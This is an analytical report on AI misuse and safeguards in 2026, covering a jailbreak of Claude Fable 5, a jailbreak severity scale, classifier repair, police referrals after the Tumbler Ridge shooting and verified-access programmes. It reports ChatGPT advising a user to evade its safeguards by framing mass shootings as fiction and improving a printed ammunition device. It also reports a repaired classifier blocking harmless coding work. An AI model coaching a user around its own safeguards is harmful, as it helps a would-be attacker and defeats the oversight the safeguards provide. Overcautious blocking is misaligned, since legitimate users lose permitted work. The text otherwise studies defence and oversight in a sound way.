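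A ban or refusal may therefore prevent only the extra harm that the better model would have made possible, but that can still be valuable. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to collect Claude Fable 5's answers on cybersecurity but gave up because of the safeguards. It turned instead to Anthropic's older, weaker Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, whose safeguards did not stop it.

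Sharing information can close some of these gaps. The dating apps used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for images and suggested replies, so Anthropic passed its findings to those companies and gave details of the apps to Apple and Google. Publishing technical details can help victims search their networks, although attackers also learn which web addresses to abandon.

### What the published cases leave out

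These reports are good evidence that serious misuse happens and that providers sometimes find it late, but poor evidence of how often either happens. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse". It may have stopped many simpler attempts within minutes and left them out, and it may have missed attacks worse than any in the report.

Some omissions concern the companies' own interests. OpenAI's June report is about campaigns against data centres and against OpenAI itself, and much of Anthropic's September report accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models. The accusations may still be true, but outsiders cannot examine most of the account records behind them.

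Anthropic's report describes a case of misuse that the company initially missed. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce propaganda for a radio station, which broadcast it daily. Anthropic first identified the network after a tip from outside investigators. Without the tip, the account might have stayed open much longer.

A systematic search is more informative than a collection of striking cases. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity connected to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate biological research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The review gives a rough idea of how common worrying projects were among the users Anthropic could identify, but it excludes any who hid their connection to these institutions.

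If a provider and outsiders searched for misuse independently, comparing their lists could give an estimate of how much each had missed. Suppose the provider found 100 malicious operations, outsiders found 50, and 10 were on both lists. The provider would have found a fifth of the outsiders' cases. If it also found a fifth of all cases, the total would be about 500. In practice, both would tend to find the most careless attackers, so the true total would probably be higher. This calculation can't be made from the published case reports, because the companies share leads and do not list everything they find.

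### The bypass of Fable 5 as an incident

A provider may also have to respond to a weakness before anyone has used it in an attack. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

The US government learned of the researchers' report and on June 12 imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The suspension completely contained the bypass, but it also stopped all legitimate use.

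Anthropic disputed the government's reasons, objecting that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Its later tests supported the view that the danger was small. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

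Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to bring back its best public model. The comparison is still strong evidence that an attacker could have obtained the outputs in Amazon's report elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the method could never have produced something more dangerous.

To repair the safeguard, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed with Anthropic that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the suspension.

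The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. According to The Decoder, users had already complained about excessive restrictions when the model first came out. Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the repair was worth blocking them. The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, and an attacker could look for a variation.

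### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide whether the bypass justified withdrawing the model. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale combines scores for four properties into a rating from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

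| Property | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on one vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
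| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak scores 0 overall, however easy it is to use. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. One reason to raise it is a single very dangerous result, such as an unknown vulnerability in widely used software. Without this exception, a secret jailbreak that worked only once could score too low, because it would get few points for breadth or discoverability.

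Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because ordinary security scanners already detect it. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, the June bypass of Fable 5 would also score at or near 0 by this reasoning.

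Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools helps a company decide what to repair first, but it can hide a growing danger. If five companies release models that can all find the same serious vulnerabilities, a jailbreak of any one model adds little, so each company could give its own jailbreak a low score. Attackers would still be much better off than before the models existed. Governments would need a separate measure of what attackers can do with all available models together.

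Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's draft scoring system for jailbreaks with those that security teams use for software vulnerabilities. The best known, CVSS, rates how severe a vulnerability is, while another, EPSS, estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it. Anthropic's draft combines both kinds of information into one number. A single number is convenient in an emergency, but two jailbreaks with the same score might need different responses. A company might have to fix a public jailbreak within hours but have weeks to fix one with the same score that only a trusted tester knows about.

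The scale is useful only if a score leads to action. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic has promised to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also creating a team to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock, which should prevent delays in handling reports that arrive over a weekend.

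### Repairing a safeguard from a few examples

Confirming a jailbreak quickly helps only if the provider can also repair the safeguard quickly. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues proposed that developers prepare to repair safeguards soon after an attack appears, instead of relying on a defence that no attack can beat. They gave a language model a few examples of a new jailbreak, had it write many similar ones, and used these to update the defence.

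The best method tested was to further train a classifier that checks prompts. After seeing one example of each jailbreak strategy, the classifier reduced the success rate of similar attacks by a factor of more than 240, and of attacks that differed more from the examples by a factor of more than 15. A jailbreak that had worked 48% of the time would then work less than 0.2% of the time in the first case and less than 3.2% in the second. The weaker result matters because an attacker who learns of a repair will try something less similar. The method also needs an example of an attack, so it cannot prevent the first successful one.

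Rapid response has since become part of companies' plans. Anthropic's 2025 plan for models that need stricter safeguards listed it as a separate measure, alongside offline monitoring and a programme that pays people to find jailbreaks. The repair of Fable 5 followed the same general steps: a technique was reported, and a classifier was trained to block it. The repair took less than three weeks, with the model switched off. If the model had stayed online, attackers could have used the technique throughout that time.

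Attackers can also use automation to work faster. According to Anthropic, one AI company that wanted to copy Claude's reasoning sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different extraction technique. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but the company then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked. A repair that blocks one technique gains the provider very little time if the attacker has 20 others ready.

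A provider can sometimes block a whole family of techniques by changing how the service works. Attackers often altered earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing anything that comes before that reasoning. Rephrasing the request does not get around this restriction, because it does not depend on a classifier recognising the attacker's wording. But it applies only to new accounts, so someone who steals the key to an older account may still be able to use the method.

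## When a provider reports a user to the police

Closing an account or repairing a classifier keeps a user from getting more help from a model, but it does not stop someone who already has a gun and means to use it. If a user's conversations suggest that they may hurt people, the provider can tell the police, but either reporting or not reporting can turn out to be a mistake. OpenAI did not report a user who later killed eight people in February 2026. In December, police in South Korea raided the home of a man whom Anthropic had reported for what was apparently a joke.

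### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), these systems look for misuse, including use that may further violence. Staff then reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. They banned the account but did not contact the police.

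OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about what the reviewers thought. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed its user posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended telling the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

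On February 10, 2026, eight months after the ban, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. OpenAI discovered only after her name became public that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which it then passed to the police.

Detection worked in June 2025, when an automated system picked out a dangerous account on a service with hundreds of millions of users and a human reviewer received the flag. There was also enough time, since eight months is far longer than any reviewer needs.

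The ban failed. OpenAI already had a system for recognising people who return after a ban for violent activities, and it missed this one.

Upfront refusal seems to have failed too. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two Mother Jones articles, one of which quotes unnamed sources. They report that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical, called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute", and later suggested how to make it work better. A court ruling separately mentions conversations containing "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons.

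Nobody knows whether a report to the police would have prevented the killings. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent them, according to Turki's *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026). That is true only if the police would have found grounds to act in June 2025 and their action would still have made a difference eight months later. A report would at least have alerted people who could visit the shooter and speak to her family, which OpenAI could not do.

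### What refusals and bans leave undone

Refusing to help with a biological weapon may stop the project, because the attacker lacks the knowledge. A shooting takes much less knowledge. If ChatGPT had refused every question about weapons, Van Rootselaar would have had less help and perhaps less encouragement, but she might have been just as dangerous.

Some threats also come without a request that the model could refuse. For example, a user may tell a chatbot that they are going to attack a building. The model can answer kindly, suggest a helpline or end the conversation, but the provider still has to decide what to do about the threat.

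A ban can make the danger harder to see. Once OpenAI had closed the first account, it could no longer see whether the user's plans were becoming more definite, and it had not asked anyone else to watch. Because its systems did not connect the second account to the first, anyone reviewing the new conversations would have lacked the evidence that led to the ban. A ban without a report is reasonable when a user is merely breaking the rules, but when the provider thinks the user might kill someone, it leaves nobody monitoring them.

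The provider could instead leave the account open and watch it closely, but it would then be supplying a model to someone who may be planning violence. OpenAI has promised to improve how ChatGPT calms users down and directs them to local support. That could help a person who is wavering, but it is a poor substitute for a report if the person has already decided to act.

### The threshold for a referral

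In June 2025, OpenAI's threshold for reporting a user to the police required a threat to be both credible, meaning the person might really carry it out, and imminent. Requiring both keeps reports rare and gives the police a reason to act at once. But the earlier a provider notices that someone is moving towards violence, the less likely the case is to count as imminent, even though the police would have more time to intervene.

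O'Leary's letter, dated February 26, 2026, describes looser criteria. OpenAI had begun refining them "several months" earlier with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Under the new criteria, a user can count as posing a risk of imminent violence without ever discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under this protocol OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

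That statement is weak evidence that the new threshold is good, because OpenAI made it knowing what the user had done. A fairer test would mix the June 2025 conversations with those of other people banned for violent content and have reviewers who did not know the outcome apply the new criteria. The criteria would be a clear improvement if the reviewers referred her and three others, but if they referred her and 5,000 others, the police might have the same problem as a security team with too many alerts. O'Leary did not say how many more accounts the company now refers.

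If the criteria changed several months before the letter, they may well have changed before the shooting. O'Leary does not mention OpenAI applying the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. A provider that lowers its threshold for reporting should recheck its old cases. This would be manageable if it covered only accounts that people had already reviewed for violence, and if the records still existed.

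Anthropic's published rule is broader and vaguer. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), the company's privacy policy allows it to share personal data with law enforcement when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The quoted wording does not require the harm to be imminent or specify when the company will share data.

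The Government of British Columbia wants Canada-wide standards for all AI companies, with "clear reporting thresholds". A common threshold would make it harder for a company to attract users by promising to report less. It would have to be specific enough for reviewers at different companies to reach the same decision about the same conversation, and "imminent and credible" is too vague for that.

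### Lawsuits and inquiries

By late November 2026, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 41 lawsuits in a California federal court over the shooting. Victims' families brought the first seven. Another 30 came from school staff and from students who were there, as Chiang reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (2026). Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he accused of walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). In September, British Columbia sued the company for failing to notify the authorities, as Moon reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

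Altman had apologised in April, writing that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. In court, the company denies that it was required to. It first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, because they concern the province's policing, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools, and the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California, and that British Columbia's rules on wrongful death could limit some families' compensation to little more than funeral costs.

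On November 18, OpenAI and Altman asked the judge to dismiss all the suits. They argued that they had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment, the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech, protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. The free speech argument applies more clearly to claims about what ChatGPT told the shooter than to the complaint that OpenAI's staff read a warning and did not pass it on.

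On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on OpenAI's request to keep the chat logs secret. OpenAI had cited the continuing police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT. She ordered the logs released on December 8, apart from narrow redactions and the conversations about weapons and explosives. She did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to report the user, but the logs should let outsiders judge how alarming the conversations were.

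Several official inquiries are also under way in Canada. The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general to provide update on legal options* (2026) reported that British Columbia's public safety minister said in May that the police investigation was in its final stages and that there would be a coroner's inquest. The province's privacy commissioner is conducting a separate investigation and ordered OpenAI to produce documents. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that the company challenged that order in the province's Supreme Court in October.

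A 30-year-old from Washington state also faces a criminal charge in connection with the shooting, according to *‘I shot them’* (Holliday, 2026). OpenAI's staff may therefore not be the only people who face questions about what they knew beforehand.

### The users Anthropic reported

Anthropic reported at least three users to the authorities between August and early December 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) retells the first case from reporting by The San Francisco Standard, a local news site. On a Friday afternoon in August, a man told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told the Standard that he had been joking, and as of September 4 the police had not arrested or charged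 him.

An Anthropic spokesperson described this as the company's process "working as intended". If so, the process was slow. A man who meant what he wrote would have had the whole weekend and all of Monday to act, longer than the 64-hour weekend delay that Schwartau warned about.

The second case moved faster. On September 26, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and less than a day later she allegedly told it that she had a new gun. Citing the arrest documents, Constantin reports that Anthropic's monitoring detected the messages and a human review team passed them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. By September 30, she faced a felony charge under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. The sheriff said she later told them that she uses AI like a "diary".

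In November, a man in his 40s in Namyangju, near Seoul, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters, apparently as a joke after becoming frustrated with Claude's answers. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes how Anthropic gave the message and the user's details to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police. On December 2, officers went to the man's home to look for explosives, with a tactical unit in case of an emergency. They found no hazardous materials and closed the case.

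None of these cases is evidence that a report prevented an attack. They are also not good evidence that reports are usually mistaken, because a report that led the police to help someone quietly would be unlikely to make the news.

These decisions were probably easier than the one OpenAI faced. All three users named a target, and two claimed to have a gun. Two of the threats were against Anthropic or its staff, which the company has good reason to take seriously. That it reported these threats does not show that it would report a vaguer threat against a school in another country.

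### A duty to warn

Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the school, argues in one of the lawsuits that OpenAI had a legal duty to act on its reviewers' warnings. His filing relies on a California case that established that psychotherapists have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's lawyers answer that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

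That may be a good legal answer, but it does not address the reason for the therapists' duty. Like a therapist, an AI provider may be the only one who knows about a threat. The more important difference is how well each knows the person. A therapist can ask questions, has some training in assessing danger and usually knows the patient's history. A reviewer at an AI company has only a transcript, and may not know whether the user is a teenager with a rifle or a novelist.

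A duty could account for this by applying only when a trained reviewer has read the conversation and judged the threat credible. If the plaintiffs are right about the two employees, that duty would have covered Tumbler Ridge. But it would give companies a reason to review fewer conversations, because the duty would not apply to conversations that no one had reviewed, so lawmakers would also have to set a minimum standard of monitoring.

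Penalties for failing to report create the opposite temptation, which is to report too many people. Security analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they forwarded doubtful alarms because they feared the consequences of missing a real attack. A company would do the same if it could lose a lawsuit for failing to report one killer but risked nothing by reporting a thousand harmless people.

Most of the people a provider reported would be harmless, because most alarms about rare misuse are false. Many people would accept this if each report led only to a short visit from an officer and gave a fair chance of preventing a school shooting. It is much harder to accept if the visit involves an armed unit or ends in a felony charge, and the provider does not control what happens after it makes a report. A report could itself be dangerous where the police mistreat people, so the right threshold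 for reporting may differ between countries.

Reporting could also discourage people from seeking help. Some people write down violent thoughts to calm themselves, or because they have nobody to tell. If they learn that a company may send their words to the police, they may stop, or move to one of the "near-endless chatbot options" that Wilkins mentions in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026). The provider would then lose the chance to calm them and to notice the few who are dangerous. The size of this effect is uncertain. At least one dangerous user, Van Rootselaar, returned to ChatGPT even after OpenAI had banned her.

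These objections support a high threshold and careful human review more strongly than they support never reporting. The case for reporting is strongest when a user has named a victim or described preparations and a trained reviewer believes the user, even if the attack may be months away. Providers could also publish how many users they report and, where the police will tell them, how many reports led to an arrest, an offer of help or an apology.

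## Dividing the work between refusal, verified access and detection

Many people who ask an AI model for an exploit have permission to test the system they want to attack. Refusing all such requests would obstruct legitimate security work, but granting them all would leave the provider to catch criminals afterwards. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly relied on verified access, under which users face fewer restrictions once the provider has checked their identity and purpose.

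Under this arrangement, the provider refuses to give anyone the most dangerous help, such as instructions for a biological weapon, and relies on detection for ambiguous requests that each do little harm. Some dual-use help is too dangerous to give to strangers but is ordinary work for a professional. The provider refuses it by default, but gives it to verified users and monitors what they do with it.

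Verification also makes unverified users look more suspicious. Suppose 10,000 people ask a service for exploit code and 100 of them are criminals. If 90% of the legitimate users pass the provider's checks and only 5% of the criminals do, the verified group contains 8,910 legitimate users and 5 criminals, or about one criminal in 1,800. The unverified group contains 990 legitimate users and 95 criminals, or about one in 11. This makes it much safer to help verified users and easier to justify refusing the rest, but the 990 legitimate users who did not pass, perhaps students or hobbyists, still get refusals.

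### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI began with a pilot in February, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April, it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber for the most thoroughly vetted users. This model refuses less security work and can analyse a compiled program without its source code.

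The programme is now called Daybreak. Its Blue tier is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to incidents. According to OpenAI's help page, individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity and protect their account with a physical security key. The Red tier, for penetration testing and writing exploits, is open only to approved businesses and has stronger checks.

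Only Red members currently get fewer refusals from Astra, OpenAI's strongest model line, although OpenAI says it is working on extending this to Blue members. In OpenAI's earlier comparison, Astra completed 92% of exploit tasks under Daybreak Blue, but Blue members cannot yet use Astra that way.

Even after approval, the standard safeguards apply until someone switches Daybreak on for a request or project, so employees don't use the more permissive setting by accident. Members may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* reports that thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces use Daybreak. The article describes the Red tier as having almost no safeguards, but OpenAI warns that some safeguards can still block Red members.

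### Project Glasswing and its successor

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April 2026, it withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to selected organisations to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

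By early June, after two months of lobbying by organisations, Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The headline refers to the companies' power to decide which defenders get the best models. OpenAI had written in April that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Yet it approves each Daybreak application and considers, among other things, how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. That judgement leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, unlike a passport check, which is fairly objective.

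In October, Anthropic opened Mythos to more applicants through its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest tier, Specialized Access. The table compares these tiers with OpenAI's.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models, but not on Astra | Identity and intended use |
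| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Businesses | Specialised security models; fewer refusals on Astra | Separate approval and stronger verification |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities | Identity, type of work and account security |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Also evidence of the team's past work or accreditation, and background checks on staff |
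| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government |

Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, but within those limits verification makes a large difference. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy. The difference between a verified defender's access and an ordinary customer's is therefore in the safeguards.

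Anthropic normally keeps verified users' conversations so that it can look for misuse, and people may review what its systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support the human review that the programme normally requires, so only exempt organisations can join through Bedrock. These organisations get both fewer refusals and less monitoring, so Anthropic depends heavily on having chosen them well. OpenAI is stricter with GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for selected Red members. Customers with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing before using it.

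A provider can also give defenders a powerful model's results without giving them access to the model. Since August, Anthropic's Claude Security service has used Mythos 5 to scan customers' code and suggest patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky because users cannot steer the model towards harm. But a list of vulnerabilities can also help an attacker. Anthropic intends the service for code that customers own, but an attacker might upload a copy of open-source software that a victim uses. The attacker would still need another way to write the exploit.

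### Who is left out, and who gets in

Individuals cannot apply for the tiers that cover penetration testing, even if they do it for a living. A small testing firm without a recognised credential must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. In an earlier version of the programme page, Anthropic said it considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Members of OpenAI's programme include defence organisations and law enforcement agencies, according to TechRadar.

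Vetted organisations can lose access for reasons they do not control. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), the US export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 for everyone, just as it was looking to admit more businesses. DIGIT reported that the government approved the model's return to a group of US organisations on June 26, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners in the US and abroad.

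A dishonest applicant may have genuine credentials. Anthropic allows bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting vulnerabilities to companies, to apply for Defense Access. In its September report, Anthropic describes a criminal who had broken into and extorted two companies and claimed to have collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. Those payments might have counted in the criminal's favour in a check of past work, so verified users still need monitoring.

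Thieves also have more reason to steal an account with fewer restrictions. Anthropic requires Defense Access members to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic's September report describes a stolen key that was misused for three weeks. A seven-day limit would have cut that misuse short, unless the thieves could have stolen the replacement too.

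### Verified access for biologists

Biologists got access to Anthropic's strongest models later than security teams did. In late August, the company offered a plan for academic and non-profit laboratories whose lead scientist had passed verification. The plan did not allow professional biology work on Fable, and Anthropic still limited these researchers to its Opus models. The company had just enrolled the first participants in a separate programme it was setting up with the US government.

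According to Anthropic, the Life Sciences Verification Program now gives approved professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. The company keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default, and its temporary exemption for Mythos 5.2 covers only members of the cyber programme. Approval for security work does not loosen the biology safeguards, which makes sense because experience in testing networks is no evidence that someone can be trusted with a virus.

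OpenAI's equivalent is for select institutions that have service agreements with it. Before granting access, OpenAI considers an institution's intended use and its biosafety and security controls. An institution can provide supervision that an AI company cannot, since colleagues and safety officers may notice what happens in the laboratory. But a capable scientist doing the same work at a small company may have no suitable institution to apply through.

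### Strictness that depends on the account

Besides loosening refusals for verified users, OpenAI can switch Astra to its stricter setting for accounts it considers higher risk. OpenAI has also given its monitoring systems more context for these users, which should help catch misuse spread over several conversations.

Reserving the stricter setting for suspicious accounts can spare many innocent users. For example, suppose a service has a million users, of whom 100 are malicious, and its detector labels 80 of the malicious users and 1% of the innocent ones as high risk. Stricter refusals would then affect about 10,000 innocent people instead of nearly a million. But fewer than one in 100 labelled accounts would be malicious. The label might therefore justify refusing some dual-use requests, but it would be a poor reason to close an account.

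A mistaken label can also reinforce itself. A penetration tester wrongly labelled high-risk will get more refusals under the stricter setting, and if the provider counts refusals as evidence of risk, these will seem to confirm the label. To avoid this, the provider should judge labelled and unlabelled users by the same standard and ignore refusals caused only by the stricter setting. It could also let labels expire if no new evidence appears.

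OpenAI did not explain in its September announcement how it assesses an account's risk or whether it tells the user the result. Secrecy has some benefit, because an attacker who learns that their account has been labeled risky may open a new one. But an attacker can discover the label by sending the same borderline question from two accounts and comparing the answers. An innocent user is less likely to try this and may conclude that the model is bad at security work. A provider could tell users that a stricter setting applies without revealing what triggered it, and offer verification as a way to remove the setting.

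### Greenblatt's plans and what providers did

In 2024, Greenblatt had proposed a restricted service for sensitive biology and a tolerated volume of misuse for cybercrime.

The 2026 arrangements for biology look similar to Greenblatt's plan from the outside. Ordinary users cannot get professional biology help from Fable, while vetted scientists can use Mythos. Greenblatt's plan would have kept the dangerous knowledge out of the public model, but Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, so the knowledge is still there if a jailbreak gets past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic therefore depends much more than Greenblatt's plan did on classifiers that are hard to fool. But it can adjust the boundary without retraining the main model, as it did when it cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

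Providers departed further from the cybercrime plan. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, so a model that raised that cost by 0.02% would use up Greenblatt's $100 million allowance. Mythos also finds vulnerabilities that people have missed for decades, and a single exploit for one of them might cause more than $100 million in damage.

The plan fits weaker models better. When Fable blocks an ambiguous security request, the user can often get help from an Opus model, and Anthropic looks for misuse afterwards. Greenblatt also suggested requiring identity checks if the estimated damage from cybercrime became too high. Providers introduced such checks largely because of what their models could do, without waiting for the damage to reach a threshold. This is more cautious and probably right for a model that can find unknown vulnerabilities, because waiting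 to measure the damage would mean allowing it to happen.

### The absence of reported cyber misuse on Fable and Mythos

Anthropic's September report allows a rough comparison between models with different levels of blocking. All the malicious cyber operations it describes used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The report's only misuse case of any kind involving Fable or Mythos was an attempt to copy their abilities.

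Working safeguards could explain this, but people also had less time to misuse Fable. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Fable 5 came out on June 9, and Anthropic withdrew it from June 12 to July 1, so the public could use it for only about 65 days, less than a quarter of the period. Mythos was available for longer, but only to selected organisations that had little reason to attack anyone.

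With so few cases, finding none on Fable is weak evidence that its safeguards work. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Anthropic would normally find ten cyber operations in nine months, spread evenly, and that a third of attackers would choose Fable whenever it was available. The expected number of cases on Fable would be about 0.8. If cases occur independently, the chance of finding none is e^(−0.8), or about 45%, even if the safeguards have no effect.

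Attackers also had little reason to struggle with Fable's classifiers if another model could give them enough help. DIGIT reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable to identify. And Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices, so its report might omit skilled attackers who disguised their work on Fable.

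Zhipu's failed attempt to collect Fable 5's answers on cybersecurity is better evidence. The safeguards kept a capable organisation away from the stronger model, although Zhipu continued the project with other models.

A fairer test would compare Fable and Opus over the same weeks. Anthropic could count how many malicious requests each model received per million conversations, and how often those requests got useful help. If Fable received many but rarely helped, that would show its safeguards were preventing misuse. If it received hardly any, attackers were probably going elsewhere. Anthropic would need to count as it went along, because it deletes most Fable conversations after 30 days.

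### Displacement to downloadable models

An attacker who switches from Fable to Opus is still using Anthropic's computers, where investigators may find the account. But strict safeguards can make the remaining misuse harder to see if they lead attackers to switch to a downloaded model, which Anthropic can't monitor. The safeguards still reduce harm as long as the downloaded model is worse at the task.

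That advantage may not last long. When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June 2026, it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards against misuse (Help Net Security, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*).

A developer can reduce the danger before releasing a model's weights by changing what the model learns. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model had scored 33%, so about five-sixths of the improvement over that model remained. Moonshot published the weights in early November.

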